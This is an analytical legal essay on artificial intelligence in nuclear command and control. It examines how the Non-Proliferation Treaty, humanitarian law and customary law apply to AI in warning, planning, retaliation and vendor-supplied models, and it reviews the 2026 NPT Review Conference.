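# AI in nuclear command and control: gaps in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Geneva Conventions and customary humanitarian law

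## Nuclear command and control, the uses of AI in it, and the law that might apply

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, plans nuclear strikes, presents a decision to its leader and sends the order to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, including Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Each has some version of NC3, and several are studying or adopting artificial intelligence for parts of it. Lawyers have begun to ask which existing rules apply, because the main treaties date from 1949, 1968 and 1977 and their drafters did not have such software in mind.

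The American chain of nuclear command is the best documented. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes its two enduring requirements: nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work without that order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) separates the president's authority over the weapons from the means of exercising it, which are NC3 in the strict sense. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) found little public information about AI in the nuclear systems of Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom.

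### Older automation, machine learning and the human in the loop

Computers have processed nuclear warning data since the early Cold War. American radar stations filtered cluttered returns to pick out possible missiles, and by the 1970s US satellites could automatically recognise the infrared signature of a missile plume. This older automation is largely rule-based, meaning that programmers write out the steps in advance. Saltini notes that rule-based systems do well with predictable inputs and less well in complex, uncertain situations.

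Machine learning replaces a conventional program's written steps with patterns drawn from data. As Lin (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, the system is first trained, adjusting a vast number of internal values, called parameters, until they capture regularities in its examples. It then applies those parameters to new inputs. An engineer can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output, but nobody can in general do so with an advanced learned model, because its "rules" exist only as parameters. Its conclusions are also statistical, so it may report that a sensor reading resembles a launch without being able to give a cause. For nuclear warning, there are very few real nuclear crises to learn from, so developers would have to rely on synthetic data, and Saltini doubts how reliable that data would be.

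Most of the AI under discussion for NC3 is decision support, software that gathers, sorts or recommends but does not give the order. Governments usually say that a human stays "in the loop", meaning a person must act before the system's output takes effect. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, at the US National Defense University, favours military command structures in which authority shifts back and forth between such arrangements.

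Keeping a "human in the loop" guarantees less human control than it seems to. Lin imagines a chain with no people in it from the first sensor reading up to a high-confidence recommendation, which the national leader then accepts or rejects. The leader is in the loop but knows only what the machine has reported, and people tend to defer to machines. Lin also finds it unclear whether "the loop" in official statements includes the assessment of warning data or only the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the remedy as turning human launch authority from a political principle into operational safeguards.

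### The chain from sensor to weapon

The first stage of nuclear command and control is detection. Infrared satellites would probably give the United States its earliest indication of a missile launch, followed by ground radars. To reduce false positives, the United States requires independent kinds of sensor to agree. An intercontinental attack may leave 15 to 30 minutes of warning, and a submarine-launched or hypersonic one only a few. AI could combine the sensor data faster and help to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and falsified signals. Current US early warning is more modest, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes it as semi-automated. The United States plans to use many more satellites in several orbits, some of them without the strict certification that older nuclear warning satellites had to pass. Hays asks how officers should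 weigh the lower-quality data from those satellites, and what happens to certification once learned models combine the data.

A more speculative use is predicting a launch before it happens. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* cites contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the US military is bringing AI into this "left of launch" work, which also includes ways to disable an enemy's missiles on the ground. The article is a journalist's interpretation of scattered documents, and it does not establish that a machine-learning model supplies information to the nuclear warning chain.

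Officers then have to assess whether the signals amount to an attack. In the United States they do this in a series of scripted conferences over secure lines. The first sessions are for weighing the warning data, missile attack conferences follow if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and a final round is for overseeing the sending of orders. Hays suggests that clearer data with AI could leave time for a longer discussion among more people. Some experts he cites fear that using AI at this point would instead make a miscalculation more likely, and the false alarms of the Cold War give some support to that fear.

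AI may also reach the assessment stage from outside NC3. Shanahan points to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that applies AI to surveillance data, and to the language models that staff may use to frame a problem. Their output can pass into a broader intelligence assessment and then into nuclear planning without anyone flagging it. This worry has become more concrete. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, take the launch of GenAI.mil as a sign of the department's commitment to AI across its operations. Neither account places such output in a nuclear assessment, but by Shanahan's reasoning officials might rely on it there without ever finding out.

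Most strike planning happens long before a crisis. US planners keep a library of prepared options, and Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, can tailor them as events unfold. Lin lists two plausible jobs for AI: planning cruise missile flight paths during peacetime, and offering commanders courses of action in the lead-up to a war or during it. He says nobody outside government knows how any given state uses AI for any given nuclear command purpose. Saltini's survey is older but covers more countries. She found interest in better decision support or planning in official American, British, French and Chinese texts, some of them about defence at large. For Russia she had only the writing of experts, who described AI as already in use for day-to-day decision support and saw a possible role for it in planning retaliation. A system that ranks nuclear targets by expected civilian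 deaths would be a short technical step from these uses, but it remains conjecture.

In every arrangement that Lin knows of, one or more national leaders make the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone decides. Lin wrote in 2025 that no serious proposal would entrust the decision to a computer, and governments' public positions support this. *Armageddon on Autopilot*, by Schwartz and Horowitz, does cite two American analysts outside government, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want their country to build a "Dead Hand", an automatic retaliation system of the kind associated with the Soviet Union's Perimeter. At this stage, AI is more likely to shape the information the leader sees. How much that matters depends on doctrine. Under launch on warning, a leader orders a strike based on sensor data, before any incoming weapon has detonated, whereas a state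 prepared to absorb a first strike can wait for better evidence. The United States deliberately does not say which it would do.

After choosing an option, the president authenticates the order with codes from a card kept close at hand. The Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command turn it into Emergency Action Messages. These short encrypted orders go out over several routes at once, including very low frequency radio from aircraft, which can reach submerged submarines. Crews check each message against sealed codes. AI could help spot intrusions or find a working path through a damaged network. Network defence has the clearest support in the public record of any use in the chain, since Scharre and Depp name NC3 cybersecurity as a field where AI work continues. Saltini considers a glitch in choosing a communication path far less dangerous than one in strategic decision-making. The Russian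 experts she surveyed went further and discussed semi-automatic transmission of launch orders.

Execution is the last stage of the chain. Two people must act together to launch, and most US weapons carry permissive action links, electronic locks that open only to an authorised code. Once a land-based missile has left its silo, nobody can disable it. Possible uses of AI include predicting which parts will fail, monitoring the state of the weapons and checking that a command is authentic. Hays warns that AI and the locks have conflicting purposes, because the locks are designed to slow the process down and engineers tend to tune AI for speed. In a defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress addressed the last two stages with a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities or the principle that execution requires positive human actions.

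The sources disagree on how far the United States intends to go in using AI in NC3. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and spoke of adopting it into "the nuclear systems architecture" with a human in the loop throughout. Six months later Shanahan, who quotes part of the same testimony, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. The two statements are compatible only if "directly" is read very narrowly. The Pentagon's strategy for joining up its command networks also counts against Shanahan's view. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that integrating NC3 is one of the strategy's five lines of effort, and that the strategy relies on AI to make sense of incoming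 data. On the other side, Scharre and Depp judged in 2026 that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" to other military uses of AI. The evidence supports a declared intention, some work on network defence and heavy use of AI in neighbouring conventional systems, but it does not show machine learning in the launch decision.

Much of the technology would come from private firms. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect these companies' most capable models to end up in existing military tools. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a project for the British foreign ministry, finds that critical functions are now supported by commercial cloud services, satellites and cables that armed forces do not directly control. The study deals only with non-nuclear command, but this finding also applies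 to nuclear command.

### Three bodies of law

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, regulates who may have nuclear weapons. It recognises as nuclear-weapon States the five that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. The other parties promise not to receive or make such weapons, and they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

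International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Its best-known treaties, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, mainly protect people who are in an enemy's power or out of the fight: the wounded, the shipwrecked, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. Additional Protocol I of 1977 added rules on the conduct of attacks. Attackers must distinguish civilians from military objectives, refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and take precautions. States must also review new weapons for legality. Every state has joined the Conventions, but the United States and Pakistan signed the Protocol without ratifying it, and India and Israel did neither. Some states that joined the Protocol declared that its new rules do not govern nuclear weapons.

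Customary law partly fills that gap. It is unwritten and arises when states follow a general practice in the belief that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). A customary rule binds even states that never joined the corresponding treaty, with a narrow exception for a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. The United States, for example, is not a party to the Protocol but accepts a customary duty to distinguish civilians from military objectives. A customary rule on AI in NC3 would be difficult to prove because states keep their practice secret, and a public promise of restraint may reflect policy rather than a sense of legal duty.

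### Three kinds of gap

*Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Warfare and Towards Laws* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds existing law inadequate in every respect. It combines three complaints that need different remedies: the NPT does not address modernisation through AI, opaque models make IHL hard to apply, and responsibility for an accident is uncertain. Separating them shows whether states need a new rule, an agreed interpretation of an existing one, or a body with the power to investigate.

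Silence means that no rule addresses the matter. The NPT, for instance, has no provision on the software a nuclear-weapon State uses to assess warnings of an attack on it.

Ambiguity means that a rule exists but its application is open to dispute. Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers can argue for or against applying this requirement to a program that recommends targets but does not control missiles.

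An enforcement gap exists when a rule applies but no body can establish or remedy a breach. Under the Protocol, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If a government relied on a secret model and skipped that check, the International Court of Justice could hear a complaint only if the states concerned had accepted its jurisdiction. No inspector has a standing right to examine the model. Lin argues that arms control agreements have a related problem, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs, and a determined state could disguise the code's purpose.

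### Four test cases

The same rule can seem clear when applied to one part of the chain and doubtful when applied to another. Four hypothetical cases cover the parts where AI raises the hardest legal questions.

1. False warning: an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports, with high confidence, a missile attack that is not happening. The leader has minutes to respond, believes the report and orders a launch.
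2. Target options: during a war, an AI system ranks possible nuclear strikes and attaches an estimate of civilian deaths to each. Commanders pass the ranking up, and the leader picks from it.
3. Automatic retaliation: a government builds a system that launches nuclear weapons if its leaders fall silent and sensors report nuclear detonations on its territory. Officers switch the system on in a crisis, and from then on no person has to act for a launch to follow.
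4. Outside supplier: a nuclear-armed state runs a model inside its warning or planning chain that an ally or a private company built and continues to update. The state's own officers give the orders, but they cannot fully inspect the model on which they rely.

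## Whether giving a machine authority counts as a transfer of control under the NPT

A government gives up some of its power over the use of its nuclear weapons if it lets software launch them or relies on a foreign model to warn it of an attack. Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon States to transfer control over nuclear weapons, which appears to rule out both practices, but its scope depends on the meaning of "transfer", "control" and "recipient", which the treaty does not define.

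In Article I of UNODA's text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each nuclear-weapon State promises "not to transfer to any recipient whatsoever nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The ban also covers "control over such weapons or explosive devices" and applies to transfers made "directly, or indirectly". In Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon State that joins promises not to receive such a transfer "from any transferor whatsoever".

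Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon State also must not "in any way" assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon State to manufacture or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or control over them. This assistance clause is narrower than the ban on transfer, which applies even between two nuclear-weapon States. In Article II, non-nuclear-weapon States promise not to seek or receive help in manufacturing nuclear weapons, but that promise does not mention help in acquiring control.

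### What the negotiators meant by control and recipient

The treaty's wording on transfer of control came out of a dispute about NATO. In 1960 the United States proposed a multilateral nuclear force, in which the allies would jointly man, command and control nuclear weapons. According to the PIR Center (2025), a Russian research institute, the plan became a serious obstacle in the treaty talks in Geneva because the Soviet Union insisted that non-nuclear states should have no access to the weapons in any form. The Soviet Union was mainly worried about West Germany.

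The first American draft, of August 1965, banned transfers of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state, which left room for a joint force. The Soviet draft of the following month would have denied non-nuclear states any part in owning, controlling or using the weapons, and kept the weapons out of their soldiers' hands. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), a history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, follows the two drafts through the next year of argument.

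In March 1966 the Americans proposed defining control as the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without the concurrent decision of an existing nuclear-weapon State. Their delegate explained that this decision had to be explicit and coincide with the event, and could not be "a general approval given in advance". The Soviet side rejected the definition because it would let an ally physically possess nuclear weapons subject only to an American veto. Its delegate asked what would happen if the ally found a way to open the lock. The Americans pointed to the codes and electronic devices that prevented unauthorised use.

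The United States and the Soviet Union settled the text in the autumn of 1966. The United States gave up the multilateral force, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding an end to NATO's existing arrangements. The agreed text no longer defined control. According to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2025), the American drafters had looked for ambiguous wording that would ease Soviet concerns and still leave room for NATO's arrangements.

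The range of recipients covered by the treaty widened during drafting. Early drafts dealt with states and groups of states. Malta noticed that they did not cover individuals or other entities, and the United Arab Republic (Egypt) warned that companies and other private bodies might open a loophole. The final phrase, "any recipient whatsoever", closed most of that loophole. On Shaker's reading, it covers states, groups of states, and "physical and legal persons", meaning human beings and bodies such as companies. It also rules out a nuclear-armed UN peace force.

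### Dual-key sharing and the meaning of control

In April 1967 the United States gave its NATO allies written answers about what the draft treaty would allow, which Alberque (2017) reprints in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO’s Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. The ban on transfers covered "bombs and warheads" but not delivery vehicles or delivery systems, or control over them. Allies could plan nuclear defence together as long as no control passed to them. The United States could also station its own weapons on their territory, since no transfer would take place before a decision to go to war. At that point, in the American view, the treaty "would no longer be controlling".

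About 100 American nuclear bombs are thought to be in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law* (Colangelo, 2025) describes the "dual-key" system under which they would be used. Both keys are figurative. The United States always keeps the first, and the second lets the host country refuse a launch from its territory. Shaker argues that this veto is not control, because it is not the final, affirmative power to decide on firing and because it follows from the host's sovereignty over its territory.

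Colangelo thinks nuclear sharing is lawful but finds this defence weak. He doubts that a veto leaves the host with no control at all, and suggests that an allied pilot carrying the bomb might have ultimate control over it. He relies instead on Soviet acquiescence. The Soviet Union knew the American interpretation and did not publicly contradict it during the negotiations, so he argues that "transfer" and "control" took on a special meaning, which the law of treaties respects if the parties intended it. Hayashi (2021), in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, similarly traces the original solution to an understanding that stationing the weapons transferred neither ownership nor control.

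Hood replies that such an understanding counts only if all the negotiating states shared it. The United States published its answers eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing the American position. Even Nicholas Katzenbach, the American under secretary of state, wrote in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations. Hood concludes that the treaty neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids stationing, training allied crews or joint decision-making. Her argument is the stronger one on this point, because an understanding between two governments does not establish what all the others intended.

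She does find it clear that handing over control in wartime is still a breach. Article X lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only after three months' notice, which would make little sense if the treaty lapsed when fighting began. A government therefore could not defend an otherwise forbidden AI arrangement by saying that it would take effect only in a war.

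The dispute over NATO's arrangements continues. Russia criticized them at the treaty's 2015 review conference, then cited them in 2023 to justify placing its own nuclear weapons in Belarus. The Pacific Forum (2025), an American research institute, has defended NATO's position against a Chinese report. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the French president set out a policy of "forward deterrence" that could lead to French nuclear deployments elsewhere in Europe.

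When Article I is applied to AI, "control" can therefore have two meanings. The narrow one, from the American definition of 1966, is the right or ability to fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear-weapon State's concurrent decision. The broad one is closer to the dictionary definition, in which control can mean any "restraining or directing influence".

### A state's own system

Automatic retaliation is the test case in which a machine has the most authority. The argument that a nuclear-weapon State breaches Article I by building and arming such a system needs three premises:

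1. A machine can be a recipient, because Article I covers "any recipient whatsoever".
2. Authority to launch without a further human decision is control over nuclear weapons.
3. By switching the system on, the state transfers that control to it.

If all three hold, the breach occurs when the officers arm the system, whether or not it ever fires.

The second premise has good support. When the officers switch the system on, they give the kind of general advance approval that the American delegate refused to accept as a concurrent decision. The system also has the ability to fire, though it makes little sense to say it has a right to. The 1966 definition is an imperfect fit, because it compared an ally's power with that of a nuclear-weapon State, and here there is no ally. Still, it would be odd to deny that a system able to launch by itself has control in some sense. The premise does not extend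 to the false warning or the target options, because in both cases a leader still gives the order, however poor the information behind it.

The first premise is doubtful. "Whatsoever" widens the class of recipients, but Shaker's history mentions only people and organisations. It counts private individuals as recipients even though they cannot join the NPT, so a machine's inability to join is weak evidence against the premise. A better objection is that the government's own software is part of its equipment. A person or company can receive a weapon and keep it from the state that handed it over, but a program that the state owns and runs is not a separate party. A defender of the premise might answer that an advanced model could act against its owner's wishes, but the state would then have lost control of its weapons, which is different from transferring control to someone.

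Finally, the argument fails on its third premise. One dictionary sense of "transfer", to convey something "from one person, place or situation to another", could perhaps cover a handover from officers to a machine. But it would then also cover a handover to the captain of a missile submarine, who is a physical person and so a possible recipient. If delegation inside a state counted as transfer, a nuclear-weapon State would breach the NPT by giving one of its own officers authority to fire.

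Nothing in the drafting history suggests that giving a machine authority counts as a transfer of control. The American drafts were meant to prevent any increase in the number of states and organisations with power over nuclear weapons. The Soviet draft was much stricter and did name soldiers as forbidden recipients, but only the soldiers of states without nuclear weapons. The preamble does mention the danger of nuclear war, which automatic retaliation might well increase, but the non-transfer rule addresses that danger by limiting who has the weapons. It leaves the five nuclear-weapon States to organise their own chains of command.

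The NPT therefore does not address a state's use of an automatic system to control its own nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States did promise to maintain human control. They made the promise in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference, which the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists with similar national statements. If one of them abandoned that promise and armed its own automatic system, it would not breach Article I.

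### The outside supplier

When an outside supplier provides the model, it is a second party that could receive control. Article I restricts what a nuclear-weapon State hands over, but here the state is acquiring a model. The legal question is whether the supplier gains control over the weapons through its continuing access to the model.

Whether giving a machine authority counts as a transfer of control under the NPT depends on where the model is used in the chain of command and control. A supplier may be able to change what a leader believes by interfering with detection or warning, or change what the weapons do by interfering with the transmission of orders.

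A first case is a non-nuclear ally that runs radars, uses a model to combine their readings, and passes the results to a nuclear-weapon State. If control is read narrowly, this is neither a transfer of control nor assistance in acquiring it. The ally has no right to fire the weapons, and supplying data does not enable it to fire them as long as the other state's leader decides. It has less say than the members of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, whose consultations fell outside the treaty according to the American answers of 1967. Training the ally's model on the nuclear-weapon State's own warning data would not change this. The Soviet draft would have banned sharing information useful for employing nuclear weapons, but the final text has no such clause.

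The better reading is that using an ally's model only for advice does not transfer control. The broad meaning of "control" leaves some doubt, because the model may well have a "directing influence" over a launch decision. But if that were enough, any intelligence report from an ally could amount to control. The non-aligned states that took the hardest line in Geneva objected to allies taking part in nuclear policy and decisions, and supplying a radar reading falls short of that.

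The answer changes if the ally's model feeds an automatic retaliation system. No officer then stands between the model's output and the launch, so an ally able to falsify all the readings on which the system depends could fire the weapons. Both meanings of control would cover this ability to fire without the nuclear-weapon State's concurrent decision. If the State knowingly gave the ally that access, the case for a breach is strong, and the ally's own status as a nuclear-weapon State would be no defence. Some ambiguity remains because the 1966 definition never became part of the treaty.

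A private vendor may be able to switch off its model remotely, a power that resembles the host country's key. Using it might hamper or prevent a launch but could not cause one, so Shaker's main reason for denying that a veto is control applies to the vendor as well. His other reason, which rests on territorial sovereignty, does not, because a company has no territory. The broad meaning of "control" also expressly includes "restraining" influence. Dual-key practice favours the view that an off-switch is not control, but states still dispute what that practice proves, so the point remains ambiguous.

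A vendor's power to alter the model is more serious. If the model only advises, a vendor that tampers with it can mislead officers, and the vendor's legal position is like that of the ally with the radars. If the model checks or transmits launch orders, the vendor might be able to cause a launch if it could also get past any locks on the weapons. In the 1966 exchange about an ally opening the lock, both sides treated physical ability as relevant, regardless of who had the formal right to decide. A company is also a legal person, and so falls within "any recipient whatsoever".

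The treaty does not specify when the state has *transferred* that ability. A contractor working under orders on a military base looks much like part of the crew, while one that can send updates from its own premises at its own discretion looks more like a recipient. The word "indirectly" may also matter if a foreign government can direct the company.

It is also unclear whether a state can transfer control by accident, for instance by buying a model without noticing that the vendor kept access to it. The Egyptian delegation warned in Geneva about proliferation through "omission, negligence, carelessness". In 1967 it proposed adding "in any form whatsoever" to Article I, and explained that a transfer might be temporary or might pass on only some attributes of ownership. The American and Soviet delegates opposed the addition, arguing that the article already ruled out proliferation in any form.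 Their reply supports the view that temporary, partial access can be a transfer, but it does not establish that failing to protect a system counts as transferring control of it.

A nuclear-weapon State that supplies AI to India, Pakistan or Israel may breach Article I, because the assistance clause covers "any non-nuclear-weapon State", whether or not it is a party to the treaty. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. None of the three meets that definition (India exploded its first device in 1974), so all three count as non-nuclear-weapon States, however many warheads they have. As non-parties, they have no obligations under Article II.

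If the American government supplied India with a model for nuclear warning or for sending launch orders, it would not be transferring control over India's weapons, because it has never had that control. The only possible breach would be assisting India to "acquire" control. But India already controls its arsenal, so on the natural reading of "acquire", nobody can help it to do so. The American answers of 1967 support the same conclusion, since warning and communications software is closer to a delivery system than to a bomb.

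There is a reasonable argument that some software does transfer control or help a country acquire it. A country might own warheads but have no reliable way to send an order to a submarine at sea. If control includes the ability to fire, software that provided a way would give the country control it had lacked. The treaty's phrase "in any way" also suggests a broad notion of assistance. Supplying warning and planning tools is still better read as neither a transfer of control nor assistance in acquiring it, but the treaty is ambiguous about software that connects leaders to weapons they could not otherwise fire.

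Articles I and II have no express rule about the German or Japanese government supplying the same software, because Article I binds only nuclear-weapon States and Article II contains no express promise not to help others. If a private firm sold the software without its government's involvement, the question would be what the state owes for the conduct of its nationals. Egypt had asked the negotiators to settle that question for this field, but the final text has no provision on it. North Korea differs from the other three in that its withdrawal from the treaty remains legally contested. If the withdrawal was invalid, Article II still binds it.

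### What Article III safeguards inspect

NPT inspections would not reveal any of these arrangements. The safeguards that Article III requires of non-nuclear-weapon States apply to "source or special fissionable material", which broadly means natural uranium and thorium, and the plutonium and enriched uranium that can be produced from them.

The negotiators deliberately chose that focus. According to a U.S. State Department history, the Soviet side preferred to write "activities", and the American negotiator William Foster answered that it was the materials that could be used to make bombs. He suggested covering all such material in all peaceful nuclear activities, and Article III now has almost exactly those words. Even the Soviet term would hardly have helped with AI, because nuclear command is not a peaceful activity.

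Even if the parties agreed that a vendor's remote access was a transfer of control, safeguards under Article III would not reveal it. Inspectors measure nuclear material, and a launch-control program contains none. The duty to accept safeguards also falls only on non-nuclear-weapon States that are parties to the treaty, which excludes the states most likely to run such a program. Article III's export rule covers only fissionable material and equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts only three non-nuclear-weapon parties still without a comprehensive safeguards agreement (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia). Agreements with all three would still give inspectors no right under Article III to ask who can update the model in another country's nuclear warning system. The parties would have to rely on intelligence,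 a leak or the state's own admission to discover the vendor's access.

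## The NPT's disarmament duty and the failed 2026 Review Conference

Articles I to III of the NPT leave a nuclear-weapon State largely free to choose the software in its own chain of command. Article VI concerns the existing arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon States and obliges every party to negotiate an end to the nuclear arms race. A critic could argue that modernising NC3 with AI is taking part in that race and so violates the article. The parties review the treaty at a conference roughly every five years, and in 2026 they had a chance to agree on wording about human control of nuclear weapons.

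### What Article VI requires

Under Article VI, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures for "cessation of the nuclear arms race at an early date" and for nuclear disarmament. Each must also pursue negotiations on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would cover conventional forces too. These duties apply to non-nuclear states such as Egypt and Germany as well as to nuclear-armed states such as France. "At an early date" sets a loose deadline for ending the arms race, but the article sets no deadline for disarmament.

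Article VI requires states to pursue negotiations, but it does not order them to stop improving their forces in the meantime, including with AI. The duty of good faith does limit how a state may negotiate. In 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, the International Court of Justice held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if a party insists on its own position without considering any change to it.

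The Court went further in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, which mostly concerns the law of war. The judges found unanimously that states must pursue and conclude negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament "in all its aspects". They described this as a duty to achieve a precise result. The opinion does not bind states, but it is the most authoritative reading of Article VI.

As the Court reads the rule, a government breaks it by attending talks indefinitely without meaning to finish them. But no state can conclude a treaty alone, so the lack of a disarmament treaty does not prove that any particular government is at fault. A complainant would have to examine each government's conduct. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), an account of the conference by a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, contains recent material for such a complaint. New START, the last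 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries without agreed ceilings for the first time since 1972.

### Whether AI in NC3 counts as arms racing

If "nuclear arms race" meant only a race to build more warheads, Article VI would not apply to an AI warning model, because the model does not add warheads.

That reading is too narrow. In ordinary usage, an arms race also includes making weapons faster, more accurate or harder to intercept. The NPT's preamble recalls the aim of ending all nuclear test explosions, and a test ban mainly restricts new designs. In August 1968, weeks after the treaty opened for signature, the disarmament committee in Geneva adopted an agenda that listed an end to testing, among other measures, under a heading that closely followed the words of Article VI.

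It is less certain that the phrase covers command systems. The preamble mentions nuclear weapons, stockpiles and "the means of their delivery", but not the systems that control them, so a government could reply that competition over command systems is not an arms race. The critic's best answer is that command systems partly determine what the weapons can do, since the same missile is more threatening if software finds its target sooner.

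If that answer is right, a lot depends on what the system does. A model that ranks targets might help its owner destroy an enemy's mobile missiles, which would give the enemy good reason to build more of them or keep them on higher alert. A model that only makes warning more reliable gives a rival less cause to react, even though it may sometimes fail, as in the false-warning case. Automatic retaliation is harder to classify because it threatens only an attacker, but rivals might copy it or look for ways to disable it. Article VI has no rule on where a state gets its technology, so it doesn't matter whether an outside supplier built the model.

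Even if the critic is right, the state must negotiate about such systems but may keep running them while it negotiates. Refusing to discuss them while bringing them into service would be evidence of bad faith. It is unclear whether Article VI covers AI in NC3, but the article does not ban states from adopting it.

The agreed outcomes of the 2000 and 2010 review conferences partly support the critic's argument. The practical steps agreed in 2000 include an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon States to eliminate their arsenals. They also include reducing the operational status of nuclear weapons, which broadly means how quickly forces could fire them. An AI system meant to speed up a launch is hard to reconcile with that step. In 2010 the parties recognised that non-nuclear states have a legitimate interest in constraining the "qualitative improvement" of nuclear weapons, which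 is good evidence that disarmament covers the quality of weapons. But recognising an interest is weaker than accepting a duty, and neither document mentions AI. The 2010 action plan also calls on the nuclear-weapon States to reduce the risk of accidental use, which a government could cite in favour of software that filters out false alarms.

Iran proposed stronger language in 2026, with a paragraph on "qualitative proliferation" by the United States, Britain and France, including "upgrading existing systems". The proposal, recorded in a machine-made transcript of the 18 May plenary (United Nations, *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation*, 2026), left out Russia and China. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, asked delegations to stop adding paragraphs. His first draft had criticised the modernisation of arsenals, but the final draft did not.

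### The nuclear-weapon States' reply

The nuclear-weapon States deny that they are in breach. France claimed full compliance while announcing an "upward adjustment" of its arsenal, according to WILPF's *NPT News in Review* (2026), a bulletin from a women's peace organisation that campaigns for abolition. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Belousov (2026) said that Russia had substantially reduced its arsenal and had reached the New START limits ahead of schedule, but this does not answer a complaint about the quality of its weapons.

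The five also argue that disarmament depends on security conditions. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* reports that France and Russia objected to draft wording on urgency because it would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context". China made a similar point in the *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026), blaming a worse security environment and, in particular, an unnamed "nuclear superpower". The American delegation accepted that all five have duties under Article VI and offered talks on "strategic stability". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), China dismissed these talks as an attempt to shift responsibility away from the country with the largest arsenal. Rauf reports that the United States said in its closing remarks that the NPT was "the nuclear non-proliferation treaty,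 not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

Many non-nuclear states answered that the treaty attaches no conditions to disarmament, and Brazil said there was no such thing as a perfect political context. Their argument is stronger on the duty to negotiate, since Article VI does not make that duty depend on international conditions. The five nuclear-weapon states have a stronger case on the pace and order of disarmament, because the steps that all the parties agreed in 2000 were meant to promote "international stability" and respect "undiminished security for all".

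In a joint statement on 1 May, Britain, France and the United States renewed their 2022 pledge to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use (United Nations transcript, 2026). They added that states should never delegate the ultimate decision to AI. They called avoiding nuclear war a serious responsibility, but did not say that Article VI requires human control. Costa Rica, speaking next, called human control a legal obligation derived from humanitarian law.

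### How an agreed outcome could settle the treaty's meaning

Under Article 31(3)(a) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on its interpretation or application. A review conference can produce such an agreement when its final document records what the parties take an article to mean. The parties adopt that document by consensus, meaning that no state present formally objects.

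Consensus alone is not enough. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that the form of a decision matters less than whether it expresses agreement in substance on what the treaty means. States sometimes let a text pass because it is too vague to object to. The agreement must also include all the parties. In 2014 the International Court of Justice refused to treat certain whaling resolutions as subsequent agreements because some parties, including Japan, had not supported them. The NPT has 191 parties, and Flatoff and Kimball count diplomats from 130 states at the 2026 conference. An absent party's silence can count as acceptance only if the circumstances called for it to react.

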